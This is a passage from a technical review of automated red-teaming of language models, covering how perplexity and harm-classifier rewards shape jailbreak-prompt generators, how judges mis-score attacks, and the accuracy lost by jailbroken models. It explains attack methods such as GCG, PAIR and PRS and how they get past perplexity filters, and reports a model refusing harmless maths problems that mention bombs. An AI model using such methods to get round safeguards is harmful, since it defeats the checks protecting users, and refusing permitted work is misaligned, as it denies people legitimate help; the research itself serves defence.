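All of this describes where training would end if it ran perfectly and for long enough. Real training starts from a fluent model, changes it in small steps and ends when someone stops it. The generator can learn only from texts it writes, and a modern instruction-tuned model may seldom write a loop in a short prompt.

Imperfect optimisation can produce much better text than exact optimisation. Translation systems normally use beam search, which keeps only a few candidate translations at each step and often misses the most probable one. With ten candidates, Stahlberg and Byrne's system missed it for 57.7% of sentences but scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. With exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, the system scored 2.1.

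Stopping training early also restrains the generator. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that stopping once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point is a form of KL penalty, and that adding an explicit penalty often makes little difference. A generator stopped early would probably write much as it did before training, but somewhat more blandly, with fewer unusual prompts and perhaps fewer errors.

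It is uncertain how long that stage lasts. He et al. found that rewards based on a model's own confidence often improved its accuracy at first, but eventually reduced it in nearly all the settings they tried. Outputs can also concentrate quickly on one answer. In one test, they trained on each of four problems separately and rewarded whichever answer was most common. Within 50 steps, that answer's share rose from 7–15% to more than 98% on all four. A perplexity reward spread over many goals would probably concentrate outputs more slowly.

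A team relying on early stopping would also have to know when to stop, and it couldn't judge that from the training reward. In He and colleagues' longer runs, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Perplexity would likewise keep improving as the prompts turned into repetitive loops, so the team would have to read the prompts or test them on the target.

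## Fluent, successful and harmful: three different properties

Perplexity depends on the prompt and the scoring model, so it cannot replace testing finished prompts on the target. Success depends on the target's response and on the judge who reads it. Harm depends on what the response enables someone to do, so it matters whether the response is correct and whether that person could easily have found the same information elsewhere.

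### Plain requests and refusals

A harmful request in plain English is usually fluent and unsuccessful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 such requests from AdvBench, unchanged, to three small open models. They judged the replies in three ways. Keyword matching counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A classifier trained on human preferences gives each reply a risk score. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, grades each reply against a written rubric.

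| Target | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 30% | 4% | 24% |

All three targets received the same 50 prompts, so a fixed scoring model would give identical perplexities in every row. The gap between 0% and 24% must come from the targets and their settings. Vicuna is a weak case, which Boreiko and colleagues include as a baseline because of its poor safety performance. None of these models is close to the current frontier, so the table doesn't show how often today's commercial chatbots refuse.

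The same prompt can also produce different outcomes on the same target, because a chatbot normally draws its tokens at random. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of 50 questions 100 times at an ordinary setting. Half of the questions received at least one successful reply according to the Qwen3 judge, compared with 100% according to keyword matching and about 42% according to an informal reading by hand.

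If each reply has an independent probability p of succeeding, the probability of at least one success in K replies is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one reply and 63% for 100. Judging errors accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and each request gets 100 harmless replies, the judge would, on average, record a success for 63% of requests. An attack success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts, and a high rate may partly reflect judging errors.

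Conversely, unreadable prompts can succeed, as they did when Jain and colleagues attached garbled strings to harmful requests for Vicuna. Fluency is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for success, but it could still make success more likely. *ASTPrompter* provides the most direct evidence on whether it does.

### What ASTPrompter measured

The 2025 version of *ASTPrompter* targets Llama-3.1 8B without further tuning, so the target continues text instead of answering as a chatbot. The generator starts as a copy of the same model. Each test begins with a harmless passage from Reddit. In each of three rounds, the generator adds text and then the target adds more.

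Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, estimates the probability U that a text is unsafe. If c is the conversation so far, x is the generator's text of N tokens and y is the target's continuation, the reward is

R = α · U(y) + ζ · U(x, y) + γ · (1/N) · log p(x | c).

The first term scores the target's text by itself. The second scores the two texts together, because they can be unsafe in combination even when each is safe alone. The third is the negative log-perplexity, computed by the target. During training, the generator writes two candidate texts at each point in a conversation. The algorithm ranks them by R and makes the generator more likely to write the higher-ranked one.

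The researchers compared the trained generator with four other sources of prompts. The last column shows the share of target replies that Llama Guard scored as more likely unsafe than safe.

| Source of prompts | Mean log-perplexity | Equivalent perplexity | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Llama-3.1 8B | 3.067 | 21.5 | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1 8B fine-tuned on toxicity-eliciting prompts | 3.527 | 34.0 | 7.4% |
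| ASTPrompter, γ = 0.25 | 3.667 | 39.1 | 39.0% |
| Prompts written by people | 4.275 | 71.9 | 3.0% |
| AdvPrompter, another trained generator | 4.415 | 82.7 | 5.7% |

A reward based on perplexity alone would rank the untuned generator highest, although its prompts drew the fewest unsafe replies. The trained generator's log-perplexity was 0.6 higher, and its prompts drew 15 times as many unsafe replies. At a weight of 0.25, the extra log-perplexity lowers the reward by 0.15. The mean unsafety of the target's replies rose from 0.062 to 0.425, which more than offsets that reduction if this score has a weight of 1.

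The last two rows show that high perplexity doesn't guarantee success either. The prompts written by people drew almost as few unsafe replies as those written by the untuned model.

### Why low-perplexity prompts did better

*ASTPrompter* also varied γ, the weight on likelihood, between 0 and 1. Raising it brought the generator's text closer to what the target would have written itself, but drew fewer unsafe replies. Within the range tested, a red team therefore has to accept less predictable text to get more unsafe replies.

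Yet when the researchers grouped prompts by perplexity, the low-perplexity groups had the highest share of unsafe replies for every source of prompts. The two results can both be true because varying γ compares generators, while grouping by perplexity compares prompts from the same source. The invented figures below illustrate this.

| Generator | Share of its prompts with low perplexity | Success, low-perplexity prompts | Success, high-perplexity prompts | Success overall |
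|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 3% | 1% | 2.8% |
| After training for success | 50% | 50% | 30% | 40% |

Low-perplexity prompts succeed more often in both rows, but the more successful generator writes fewer of them. Most of its improvement over the first generator comes from the content of its prompts. Training the first generator to write only low-perplexity prompts of the same kind would raise its success rate from 2.8% to 3%.

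It isn't clear why predictable prompts did better in the experiment. The paper suggests that the model is more likely to produce them, but this would explain a larger number of successes, not a higher rate. It also cites evidence that models respond best to simple instructions. The preceding conversation may also affect both a prompt's predictability and its success. Once the text has turned violent or obscene, more of the same is easy to predict and likely to draw an unsafe continuation. Because the results are pooled over three rounds, this effect can't be separated from any benefit of fluency itself.

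The experiment has other limits. All the results come from a single random seed. The target had no safety fine-tuning, so the prompts did not have to overcome trained refusals. Llama Guard supplied both the training reward and the final score, so the 39.0% may include harmless replies that it misclassified as unsafe. Every run in the sweep included unsafety scores in the reward, so none trained on perplexity alone. The untuned generator gives only a rough idea of what such a run would produce, because training on perplexity would move it further towards predictable text.

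The same method gave very different results on other models. When each generator attacked a copy of the model it started from, the mean unsafety of replies was 0.758 for Mistral 7B and 0.066 for TinyLlama. The prompts' mean log-perplexities were close, at 2.99 and 2.78, but each model scored its own prompts, so the scales may differ.

*ASTPrompter* also tests the idea that low-perplexity prompts make good examples for safety training. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to prefer text from an untuned model over text from the trained generator, then attacked it starting from two sets of prompts.

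| Starting prompts | Text scored | Before safety training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | GPT-2's replies | 0.082 | 0.046 |
| First set | Whole conversation | 0.239 | 0.204 |
| Second set | GPT-2's replies | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Second set | Whole conversation | 0.494 | 0.436 |

The unsafety of GPT-2's own replies fell by about half. Unsafety across the whole conversation fell less, probably because the conversation includes the attacker's text. The experiment shows that these examples help an old model with no previous safety training. It has no comparison group trained on high-perplexity examples, so it can't show that low perplexity made them useful.

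### Success under a fluency constraint

Boreiko and colleagues treated fluency as a condition to meet instead of a score to improve. They ran five automated attacks on ten open models that had been through safety training, using 300 harmful requests. Two of the attacks search for effective strings token by token, and the other three aim for fluent text. The researchers then adapted each attack so that its prompts would pass their bigram perplexity filter, and measured success again.

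| Attack | Approach | Average success, unconstrained | Average success, passing the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Token search | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| GCG | Token search | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| AutoDAN | Fluent by design | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| PAIR | Fluent by design | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| BEAST | Fluent by design | 0.10 | 0.10 |

All the prompts behind the last column met the same perplexity limit, but the attacks' average success rates ranged from 0.10 to 0.82. Even for PRS, the success rate varied from 0.45 on one model to 0.96 on two others. The approach explains only part of the differences between attacks, since GCG uses token search, as PRS does, but did barely better than AutoDAN.

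This filter is lenient, since it lets 99.9% of natural text pass, and a stricter one had a larger effect. PRS succeeded 63% of the time on Llama 2 7B with the lenient filter. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened it to let only 95% pass, PRS struggled to exceed 25% on a smaller set of requests. Requiring more predictable prompts can therefore exclude many of the prompts that work.

The fluent methods don't score low in every setting. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. The two best methods, one of them PAIR, use a language model to reword the request. Two versions of GCG worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on the other two models. The two studies used different targets and judges, and Boreiko and colleagues gave every target an extra set of safety instructions. Any of these differences could affect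 the ranking.

Neither study supports using perplexity to predict success, since the ranking of fluent and garbled attacks changes from one target to another.

### Answers that are no use to anyone

A success rate is also a poor measure of harm if the judge counts every reply that isn't a refusal as a success. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, but the replies they got were mostly empty or incoherent. The published example appeared to begin instructions for a bomb, but it was cut short, and the full replies contained nothing anyone could act on.

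They argue that a useful answer requires a model that is both willing to respond and capable of responding well. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has a language model grade each reply on both:

score = (1 − refused) · (specific + convincing) / 2.

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates the reply from 1 to 5 on how specific and how convincing it is, and the formula uses those ratings rescaled from 0 to 1. A reply that doesn't refuse but gets a 1 for specificity and a 2 for being convincing scores (0 + 0.25) / 2, or 0.125, while a check for refusal phrases would give it a score of 1.

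To test the score, five paid labellers rated replies from four models to requests altered by 17 jailbreaks. The team used the median rating for each of 1,361 replies. In the table, bias is the judge's average score minus the human average, both scored from 0 to 1. The last column shows how well each judge ranked the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 1 for the same order as the human ratings to −1 for the reverse.

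| Judge | Bias | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0.484 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 with a harm scale | 0.208 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT with a rubric | 0.012 | 0.846 |

The refusal check overstated success by almost half the scale. It also tended to rank the less useful jailbreaks higher, so a team that relied on it would choose worse methods as well as report inflated figures.

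Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger gap in 2026. For attacks that translate requests into less common languages, keyword matching classified 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) as successful, while their Qwen3 judge, following the StrongREJECT rubric, classified only four (2.7%) as successful. The researchers read the 50 Vicuna replies that their scorer had selected and found that 31 treated the prompt as a translation exercise and only translated the request back into English.

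Their judges also disagreed in the other direction. For an attack based on fictional scenes, the success rate was zero according to the fine-tuned classifier and 37.3% according to the Qwen3 judge, so neither judge is consistently stricter. Nguyen and colleagues had not validated their version of the rubric judge against human labels, so its figures are uncertain.

### How a jailbreak affects the quality of the answer

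Jailbroken replies may be poor because the model could never have answered well, or because the jailbreak made the answer worse. Souly and colleagues separated the two by using requests that the models would answer without a jailbreak. They applied their 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests for Dolphin, a model trained to comply with everything, and to ordinary exam questions for GPT-4o. In both cases, the jailbreaks best at overcoming refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers.

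It is hard to grade a dangerous answer without being an expert, and even harder to know how good it could have been. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by training or instructing models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost:

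tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy.

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's original accuracy that it loses when jailbroken. Jailbroken accuracy is measured only on questions the model answered, so the tax doesn't count refusals. Llama 3.1 70B originally got 93.9% of the school mathematics questions right. PAIR, a jailbreak that rewords the request in ordinary language, had a tax of up to 91%, which left about 8% of the answers correct. Some other jailbreaks reduced accuracy very little. How often a jailbreak got an answer had no clear relation to how good the answers were.

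In another test, Nikolić and colleagues reworded mathematics problems to mention bombs, drugs and other alarming subjects. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of them, although the answer to each was only a number. Two jailbreak methods that reword the prompt got it to answer over 99%, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%. All these answers would count as successful jailbreaks, even though solving a mathematics problem that mentions bombs doesn't help anyone build one.

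More recent results suggest that stronger models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models, using multiple-choice questions that were mostly about biology. The average loss of accuracy relative to the same model without a jailbreak was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6, the strongest, at its highest reasoning setting. The researchers advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model much less useful to an attacker.

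This contradicts Nikolić and colleagues, who found that larger Llama models lost no less performance than smaller ones when jailbroken. The type of jailbreak may explain part of the difference. Of the 28 jailbreaks in the Claude tests, 19 encoded the text, and stronger models were better at reading the encoded text. Rewording can change or remove part of the question, and a stronger model can't recover information missing from the prompt. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result, which would reduce any measured loss.

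The study also tested whether perplexity could predict the damage. The number of tokens a jailbreak added was a good predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.69. After length was controlled for, the prompt's perplexity had a correlation of only 0.13, which was not statistically significant. With just 28 jailbreaks, the study could have missed a moderate relation, but it gives no reason to expect more fluent prompts to produce more useful answers.

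In the tests on Claude models, GCG's garbled strings caused almost no loss at any level of capability, whereas PAIR's readable prompts caused the largest losses in the tests on Llama. This may be because GCG adds text to the question without changing it, while PAIR rewrites the question and can alter its meaning. The two results come from studies with different models and questions, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

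Even an accurate answer may add little danger. Souly and colleagues chose questions that anyone with internet access could answer well in an hour or less, so that publishing replies would be safe. A perfect score on their benchmark therefore shows that a model complied and answered well, but not that it gave anyone a new ability. Measuring that would require comparing what people can do with and without the model's help.

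How closely success matches harm depends on the failure being tested. If a chatbot insults a user, the reply itself is the harm, even if its content is inaccurate or easy to find elsewhere. Success rates are therefore a better guide to harm for insults than for instructions, which have to work before they can hurt anyone.

### How often judges are wrong

Most of these rates come from automated judges. Boreiko and colleagues checked six such judges against 2,000 replies that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, without knowing which model or attack produced each one. They counted a reply as a success only if it was both harmful and relevant to the original request.

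| Judge | Agreement with people | False alarms | Missed successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, trained for HarmBench | 92% | 4% | 18% |
| Llama 3 70B, the researchers' instructions | 91% | 10% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 8% | 14% |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 89% | 10% | 13% |
| Llama 3 70B, JailbreakBench instructions | 84% | 3% | 42% |
| Llama Guard 7B | 77% | 8% | 52% |

The two rows for Llama 3 70B show how much the instructions matter. The model missed 6% of the successes with one set of instructions and 42% with the other. The better set listed the kinds of content that count as harmful, which the model often failed to recognize without the list.

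Such errors affect high and low success rates differently. If the true rate is t, the judge raises false alarms on a share f of failures and misses a share m of successes, the reported rate is

t · (1 − m) + (1 − t) · f.

The HarmBench judge has f = 0.04 and m = 0.18, so an attack that never worked would appear to succeed 4% of the time, and one that always worked, 82% of the time. Boreiko and colleagues used this judge for their main results and measured a 96% success rate for PRS on two models. The judge's error rates must therefore vary with the attack or the target, so no single correction applies to the whole comparison. The gap between PRS and the fluent methods is still too large for errors of this size alone to explain.

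False alarms matter more when the measured rate is low. Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.6% of replies to the untuned generator in *ASTPrompter* as unsafe, and a false-alarm rate of 2.6% could produce that figure even if none were unsafe. The 10% false-alarm rate for Llama Guard 2 clearly doesn't apply here, since more replies would have been flagged. To find out whether perplexity training reduced an already low success rate further, a red team would need people to read the flagged replies.

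### Whether the prompt still asks for the same thing

A judge can also assess a reply correctly and still give a misleading result if the prompt no longer matches the original goal. Suppose a generator is asked to test whether a chatbot will help forge a passport, but it writes a clear question about how border guards detect forged passports, and the chatbot gives a detailed, accurate answer. A judge that compares the answer only with the new prompt may call it a success, but one that is also given the original goal should call it a failure, because the answer doesn't help forge a passport.

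This kind of drift is common enough that *Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate classifier to check that each generated prompt still matches its goal. Nikolić and colleagues took a simpler precaution in one version of PAIR and told the rewording model to leave the question itself unchanged.

Perplexity does not prevent prompts from drifting toward harmless requests, and may well encourage it. More people write about passport checks than about forging passports, so a question about passport checks will probably have lower perplexity than an equally well-worded question about forgery. The harmless question is also more likely to get an answer, so a careless judge could report that fluency and success had risen together.

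Scoring the prompt together with the goal would not fully solve this, because relevance is easier to score than purpose. A question about detecting forgeries is closely related to forging, and it can share nearly all its words with a question about how to forge, even though the two are requests for opposite kinds of help.

The check matters only when there is an original request to preserve. Perez and colleagues' generator searched for any question that would draw an offensive reply, so a change of subject did not matter. When a red team has a specific goal, the judge needs that goal, the prompt and the response together.

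## Combining perplexity with a reward model

A harm classifier can show which prompts work, but it may give gibberish a high score. Perplexity penalises gibberish but does not depend on the target's response. Researchers often train a generator on both, and how they combine and weight the two scores affects the prompts it produces. Adding perplexity can offset a classifier score that is too high for gibberish, but it cannot correct one that is too high for a readable prompt.

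### Four combinations

We write r(x) for the average harm score of the target's responses to a prompt x. As before, p(x) is the probability that the scoring model assigns to the whole prompt, and q(x) is the probability that the generator assigns to it. The scoring model is also the reference model.

| Combination | Score for a prompt | Does a readable prompt score higher if it becomes more predictable? |
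|---|---|---|
| Additive penalty | r(x) − w · log PPL(x) | Yes |
| KL penalty | r(x) − β · log( q(x) / p(x) ) | Yes |
| Product | r(x)^b · p(x)^c | Yes |
| Hard threshold | r(x) if the prompt is fluent enough, otherwise 0 | No |

*ASTPrompter* adds a perplexity penalty to the reward. Perez and colleagues use a KL penalty, which also lowers the score of any prompt that the generator writes more often than the reference model would. Lee and colleagues multiply the reward terms. A hard threshold on perplexity works like a filter inside the reward.

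The additive penalty averages over tokens, while the KL penalty and the product use the probability of the whole prompt.

### What the generator converges to

One formula covers the first three combinations. Suppose a team gives the log-likelihood a weight of a and adds an entropy bonus with a weight of t. The generator should then

maximise E[ r(x) ] + a · E[ log p(x) ] + t · H(q).

Written as a sum over texts, this is

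Σ q(x) · [ r(x) + a · log p(x) − t · log q(x) ].

The expression in square brackets equals t times the logarithm of p(x)^(a/t) · exp(r(x)/t) / q(x). Let Z be the total of p(x)^(a/t) · exp(r(x)/t) over all texts, and let

q\*(x) = p(x)^(a/t) · exp(r(x)/t) / Z.

The objective then becomes t · log Z − t · KL(q ‖ q\*). Z doesn't depend on the generator, so the objective is highest when q matches q\* and the KL divergence is zero. When r(x) is zero, q\* is the optimum for perplexity alone.

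When the fluency weight a equals the entropy weight t, the objective has an ordinary KL penalty with β = t, and the generator converges to a distribution proportional to p(x) · exp(r(x)/β). Setting a to zero removes fluency from the objective. As t approaches zero, the generator puts all its probability on the text with the highest r(x) + a · log p(x), so an additive fluency penalty without an entropy bonus still leads to collapse.

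The earlier example has three possible texts, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the reference model. If only the third exposes a failure, it has a harm score of 1 and the others have 0.

| Likelihood weight a | Entropy weight t | First text | Second text | Third text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 (a KL penalty) | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
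| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With an entropy bonus, increasing the likelihood weight gradually moves probability away from the text that works. Without the bonus, the generator always writes the third text until the weight reaches about 1.09, then always writes the first.

The product fits the same formula if the generator writes each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is trained to do this. Lee and colleagues note that, for text, this training is equivalent to reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. With t = 1, their product corresponds to a reward of b · log r(x) and a likelihood weight of c. If c is also 1, the optimum is the same as for a KL penalty of weight 1 on that reward. The product and the KL penalty therefore differ more in how they train the generator than in the optimum they train it towards.

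### Choosing a weight

Suppose a generator trained with an additive penalty can write three prompts. A gibberish prompt has a harm score of 0.70 because the classifier misjudges the response to it. A readable prompt that exposes a real failure scores 0.60, and a bland question scores 0.02. These figures are invented. The last three columns give the harm score minus w times the log-perplexity.

| Prompt | Harm score | Log-perplexity | w = 0.02 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.6 |
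|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 0.70 | 7.0 | 0.56 | 0.00 | −3.50 |
| Real failure | 0.60 | 3.7 | 0.53 | 0.23 | −1.62 |
| Bland question | 0.02 | 2.5 | −0.03 | −0.23 | −1.48 |

The gibberish scores highest at any weight below 0.03, the point where 0.70 − 7.0w equals 0.60 − 3.7w. The real failure scores highest from there to 0.48, and the bland question does at higher weights. The range of useful weights is fairly wide, but a team can't calculate it in advance because it depends on the scores of prompts that training hasn't found yet. In *ASTPrompter*'s tests of different weights, higher weights likewise led to more predictable prompts and fewer unsafe replies.

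A weight inside the useful range can still fail early in training. Until the generator finds real failures, it produces only gibberish and bland questions, and the gibberish scores higher at any weight below 0.15. At w = 0.1, training might therefore favor gibberish at first, although the real failure would score highest if the generator ever wrote it.

The candidates could also include a fluent false positive, a readable prompt whose harmless response the classifier wrongly gives a harm score of 0.80. Its log-perplexity is 3.0. It beats the real failure on both measures, so it has the higher combined score at every weight. Raising w widens its lead over the real failure, and once w passes 1.56 the bland question ranks above both. A threshold doesn't help either, because any limit that lets the real failure through also lets the false positive through.

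Some of the successes that Hong and colleagues report look like classifier mistakes. Their generator found 196 prompts to which LLaMA2's chat version gave replies that a classifier judged toxic, and they show four of them. One prompt asks what the most important thing a child can do for a parent is. The model answers politely, if absurdly, that the question makes no sense because children can't provide support, and the classifier gives this reply an 85% probability of being toxic. The other three replies also politely reject ordinary questions, and the classifier gives them probabilities from 51% to 94%. Hong and colleagues count all four as successes, although few readers would call any of the replies toxic. Four selected examples aren't enough to estimate how many of the 196 are mistakes, but these prompts are readable enough that a perplexity term would be unlikely to exclude them.

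### Multiplying harm by likelihood

Multiplying a fluency score by a harm score can make small differences in style count for far more than differences in harm. Lee and colleagues' three examples had nearly equal toxicity scores, but a generator that produced prompts in exact proportion to the reward would write the most likely one more than 10²⁴ times as often as either of the others.

Changing the weights replaces one problem with another. Lee and colleagues warn that too much weight on toxicity would make the generator produce high-perplexity prompts that exploit the classifier's errors. When they tested this weight over a hundredfold range, the settings that produced varied prompts were much less successful than those that produced similar ones.

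They solve this with the second stage of training, in which a fresh copy of the starting model learns to imitate the prompts that cleared the thresholds for toxicity and likelihood. Each prompt counts equally, however likely it is. In one test, this stage took about two hours, compared with nearly 42 for the first.

The table shows how generators trained against a small version of Google's Gemma performed on that model and on ten others they had not attacked in training. The last column is a plain average of the ten published rates.

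| Training method | How fluency enters | Success on the training target | Average success on ten other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | KL penalty | 98.5% | 9.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with novelty rewards | KL penalty | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | Product | 11.6% | 13.6% |
| GFlowNet, then imitation | Product, then thresholds | 85.2% | 49.7% |

The generator with the highest success on its own target wrote almost identical prompts, which worked 91% of the time on one other model and never on the remaining nine. A KL penalty at that weight evidently did not prevent collapse. Training on the product alone kept the prompts varied but produced few that worked, perhaps because a safety-trained target gives the generator few successes to learn from.

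These methods differ in more than their use of fluency, so the table can't isolate the effect of the thresholds. Imitation also depends on the first stage finding enough good prompts. On a version of Llama 2, the GFlowNet found 9,021 prompts that met the thresholds, while reinforcement learning with novelty rewards found none.

### A threshold on the least likely tokens

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) use a threshold throughout training in *Stable-GFlowNet*. They found that harm classifiers give gibberish a toxicity score of about 0.2 to 0.3, which is far below the score of a real failure but well above the near-zero score of a prompt that the target refuses. Generators exploited this difference and got stuck writing gibberish.

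Kwon and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, where every small change lowers the reward even though better prompts exist elsewhere. Even a perfectly trained GFlowNet could end up there. If the reward is the toxicity score itself, the generator would write a prompt that scores 1 only four times as often as a string that scores 0.25. Gibberish strings vastly outnumber sentences, so nearly all the probability would go to gibberish. Raising toxicity to the tenth power would increase the ratio from four to about a million, which is still tiny compared with the number of possible strings.

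Their remedy looks only at a prompt's least likely tokens. If K is the set of the k tokens to which the reference model gives the lowest probabilities, the fluency score is

M(x) = (1/k) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎), summed over the tokens in K.

The reward is the toxicity score if M(x) reaches a threshold, and zero otherwise. They use k = 7 and report a good balance between success and variety with a threshold of around −10. At that threshold, the geometric mean of the seven least likely tokens' probabilities must be at least about 1 in 22,000, which is lenient enough to allow rare words and names.

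Ordinary perplexity can miss a short run of odd tokens in a long fluent prompt, as the earlier 100-token example showed. The new score ignores the ordinary tokens, so adding more of them can't hide the odd ones. Unlike a sliding window, it also catches odd tokens that are scattered through the prompt. It doesn't detect repetition, but a repetitive prompt gets no extra reward for being more predictable than the threshold requires, so it would need a high toxicity score to earn a high reward.

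The generator found no successful prompts at thresholds of −20 or lower, which let nearly everything through. With k = 1, a single rare word could disqualify a prompt, and the generator avoided proper nouns altogether. The number of distinct attacks rose with k and levelled off at about six.

Kwon and colleagues object to multiplying the reward by a power of the reference model's likelihood, as Lee and colleagues do. They call this KL regularisation. They accept that a KL penalty makes reinforcement learning more stable and its output more varied. In a GFlowNet, however, they argue that the likelihood factor distorts the distribution the generator is supposed to match and confines the generator to prompts that the reference model would already write. The optimum derived above supports this, because the factor p(x)^(a/t) favours likely prompts even among those that work equally well. The same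 factor appears in the optimum for an ordinary KL penalty, so the distortion isn't specific to GFlowNets. The penalty helps reinforcement learning more because reinforcement learning collapses more easily without one.

The experiments compared the alternatives using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the generator and its instruction-tuned version as the target. Llama Guard 3 scored the replies. Each trained generator produced 1,024 prompts. The successful ones were grouped by similarity of meaning, and each group counted as one unique attack. The table gives these counts for the standard GFlowNet and for the paper's own version, which learns by comparing pairs of prompts. The pairwise version doesn't have to estimate the total reward over all possible prompts, an estimate that makes standard training unstable.

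| Reward | Standard GFlowNet | Pairwise GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity alone | 0 | 0 |
| Toxicity times reference likelihood | 14 | 20 |
| Toxicity, with a threshold on total log-probability | 65 | 78 |
| Toxicity, with a threshold on the least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

Replacing the likelihood factor with a threshold made a much larger difference than the choice between the two thresholds, at least for the standard GFlowNet. Total log-probability depends on prompt length, and a threshold on it led to shorter prompts.

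The full method also ignores pairs of prompts whose rewards are nearly equal, because differences that small may be noise from the target or the classifier. In the ablation, adding this step raised the count from 108 to 121 and the success rate from 82.9% to 92.2%. In the main experiment, averaged over three runs, the full method found 134 unique attacks, compared with 17.67 for the GFlowNet used by Lee and colleagues. Its success rate was 92.55%, slightly below the GFlowNet's 93.75%. The improvement was therefore in the variety of attacks, and the fluency threshold accounts for only part of it.

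The greater variety of the new method's prompts made them more useful for training the target to resist attacks. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned the target to refuse prompts from one generator, then attacked it with prompts from the other. After training on the new method's prompts, the target failed against 0.03% of the older generator's prompts, compared with 22.53% of the new method's prompts when it was trained on the older generator's.

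The prompts also achieved a 93.6% success rate when a different classifier, ShieldGemma, scored the replies. This makes it less likely that the generator was merely exploiting quirks of Llama Guard, although two classifiers can make the same mistakes. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not correct the classifier's biases.

### Rewarding variety directly

A fluency threshold stops the generator from producing gibberish, but in reinforcement learning the generator can still repeat one good prompt. To discourage repetition, Hong and colleagues use a reward that combines the harm score, a KL penalty and an entropy bonus with two novelty terms. One novelty term falls as a prompt shares more word sequences with earlier prompts, and the other falls as its meaning gets closer to theirs.

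These terms change during training, so the fixed optimum derived above no longer applies. The generator receives less reward for a prompt it has already written, which pushes it toward new ones. An entropy bonus doesn't depend on past prompts, so a generator can choose at random among the same few prompts throughout training and still receive much of the bonus.

Hong and colleagues tested the parts separately. Their target was a small GPT-2 model that continued film reviews. None of the KL weights they tried gave both high success and high variety. Raising the temperature increased variety, but much less than the novelty terms did. The entropy bonus alone made little difference, and all the terms together gave the most variety at a similar success rate. Against models that follow instructions, novelty rewards also raised the success rate, probably because the generator explored more before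 converging.

Other teams got worse results with the method. It found nothing in Lee and colleagues' test on Gemma. In Kwon and colleagues' experiment, it found four unique attacks with a 36.75% success rate, while reinforcement learning without novelty terms found three with a 91.70% success rate. Teams testing their own methods may not tune a competitor's as carefully, and Hong and colleagues caution that the best weight for novelty can depend on the model and the task. Padmakumar and colleagues also tried a diversity reward. Some of their generators became more varied and more successful on kinds of failure not covered in training, but training became less stable and some runs collapsed.

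Without such a reward, prompts tend to become less varied as their success rate rises. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, aimed to reproduce the loss of variety that Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 generator and a smaller target, Phi-4-mini, took turns training against each other. The generator's reward was 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, with a KL penalty of weight 0.005. Tava measured variety as the average distance in meaning between eight prompts written for the same harmful request, over about two dozen requests.

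| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the first try, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Success on the first try, final check | 85% | 58% | 77% |
| Variety remaining at the final check | 63% | 61% | 63% |
| Variety remaining, prompts matched for length | 71% | 68% | 72% |

In two of the runs, variety rose well above its starting level before it fell. The prompts also grew longer, which may explain part of the final loss of variety, since longer prompts on the same request tend to be closer in meaning. The loss is smaller among prompts of similar length, though the length bands were wide. The range of approaches narrowed too. One of seven broad families accounted for none of the untrained generator's successes but 63% of the successes late in training, though the untrained generator had only 20 successes to classify.

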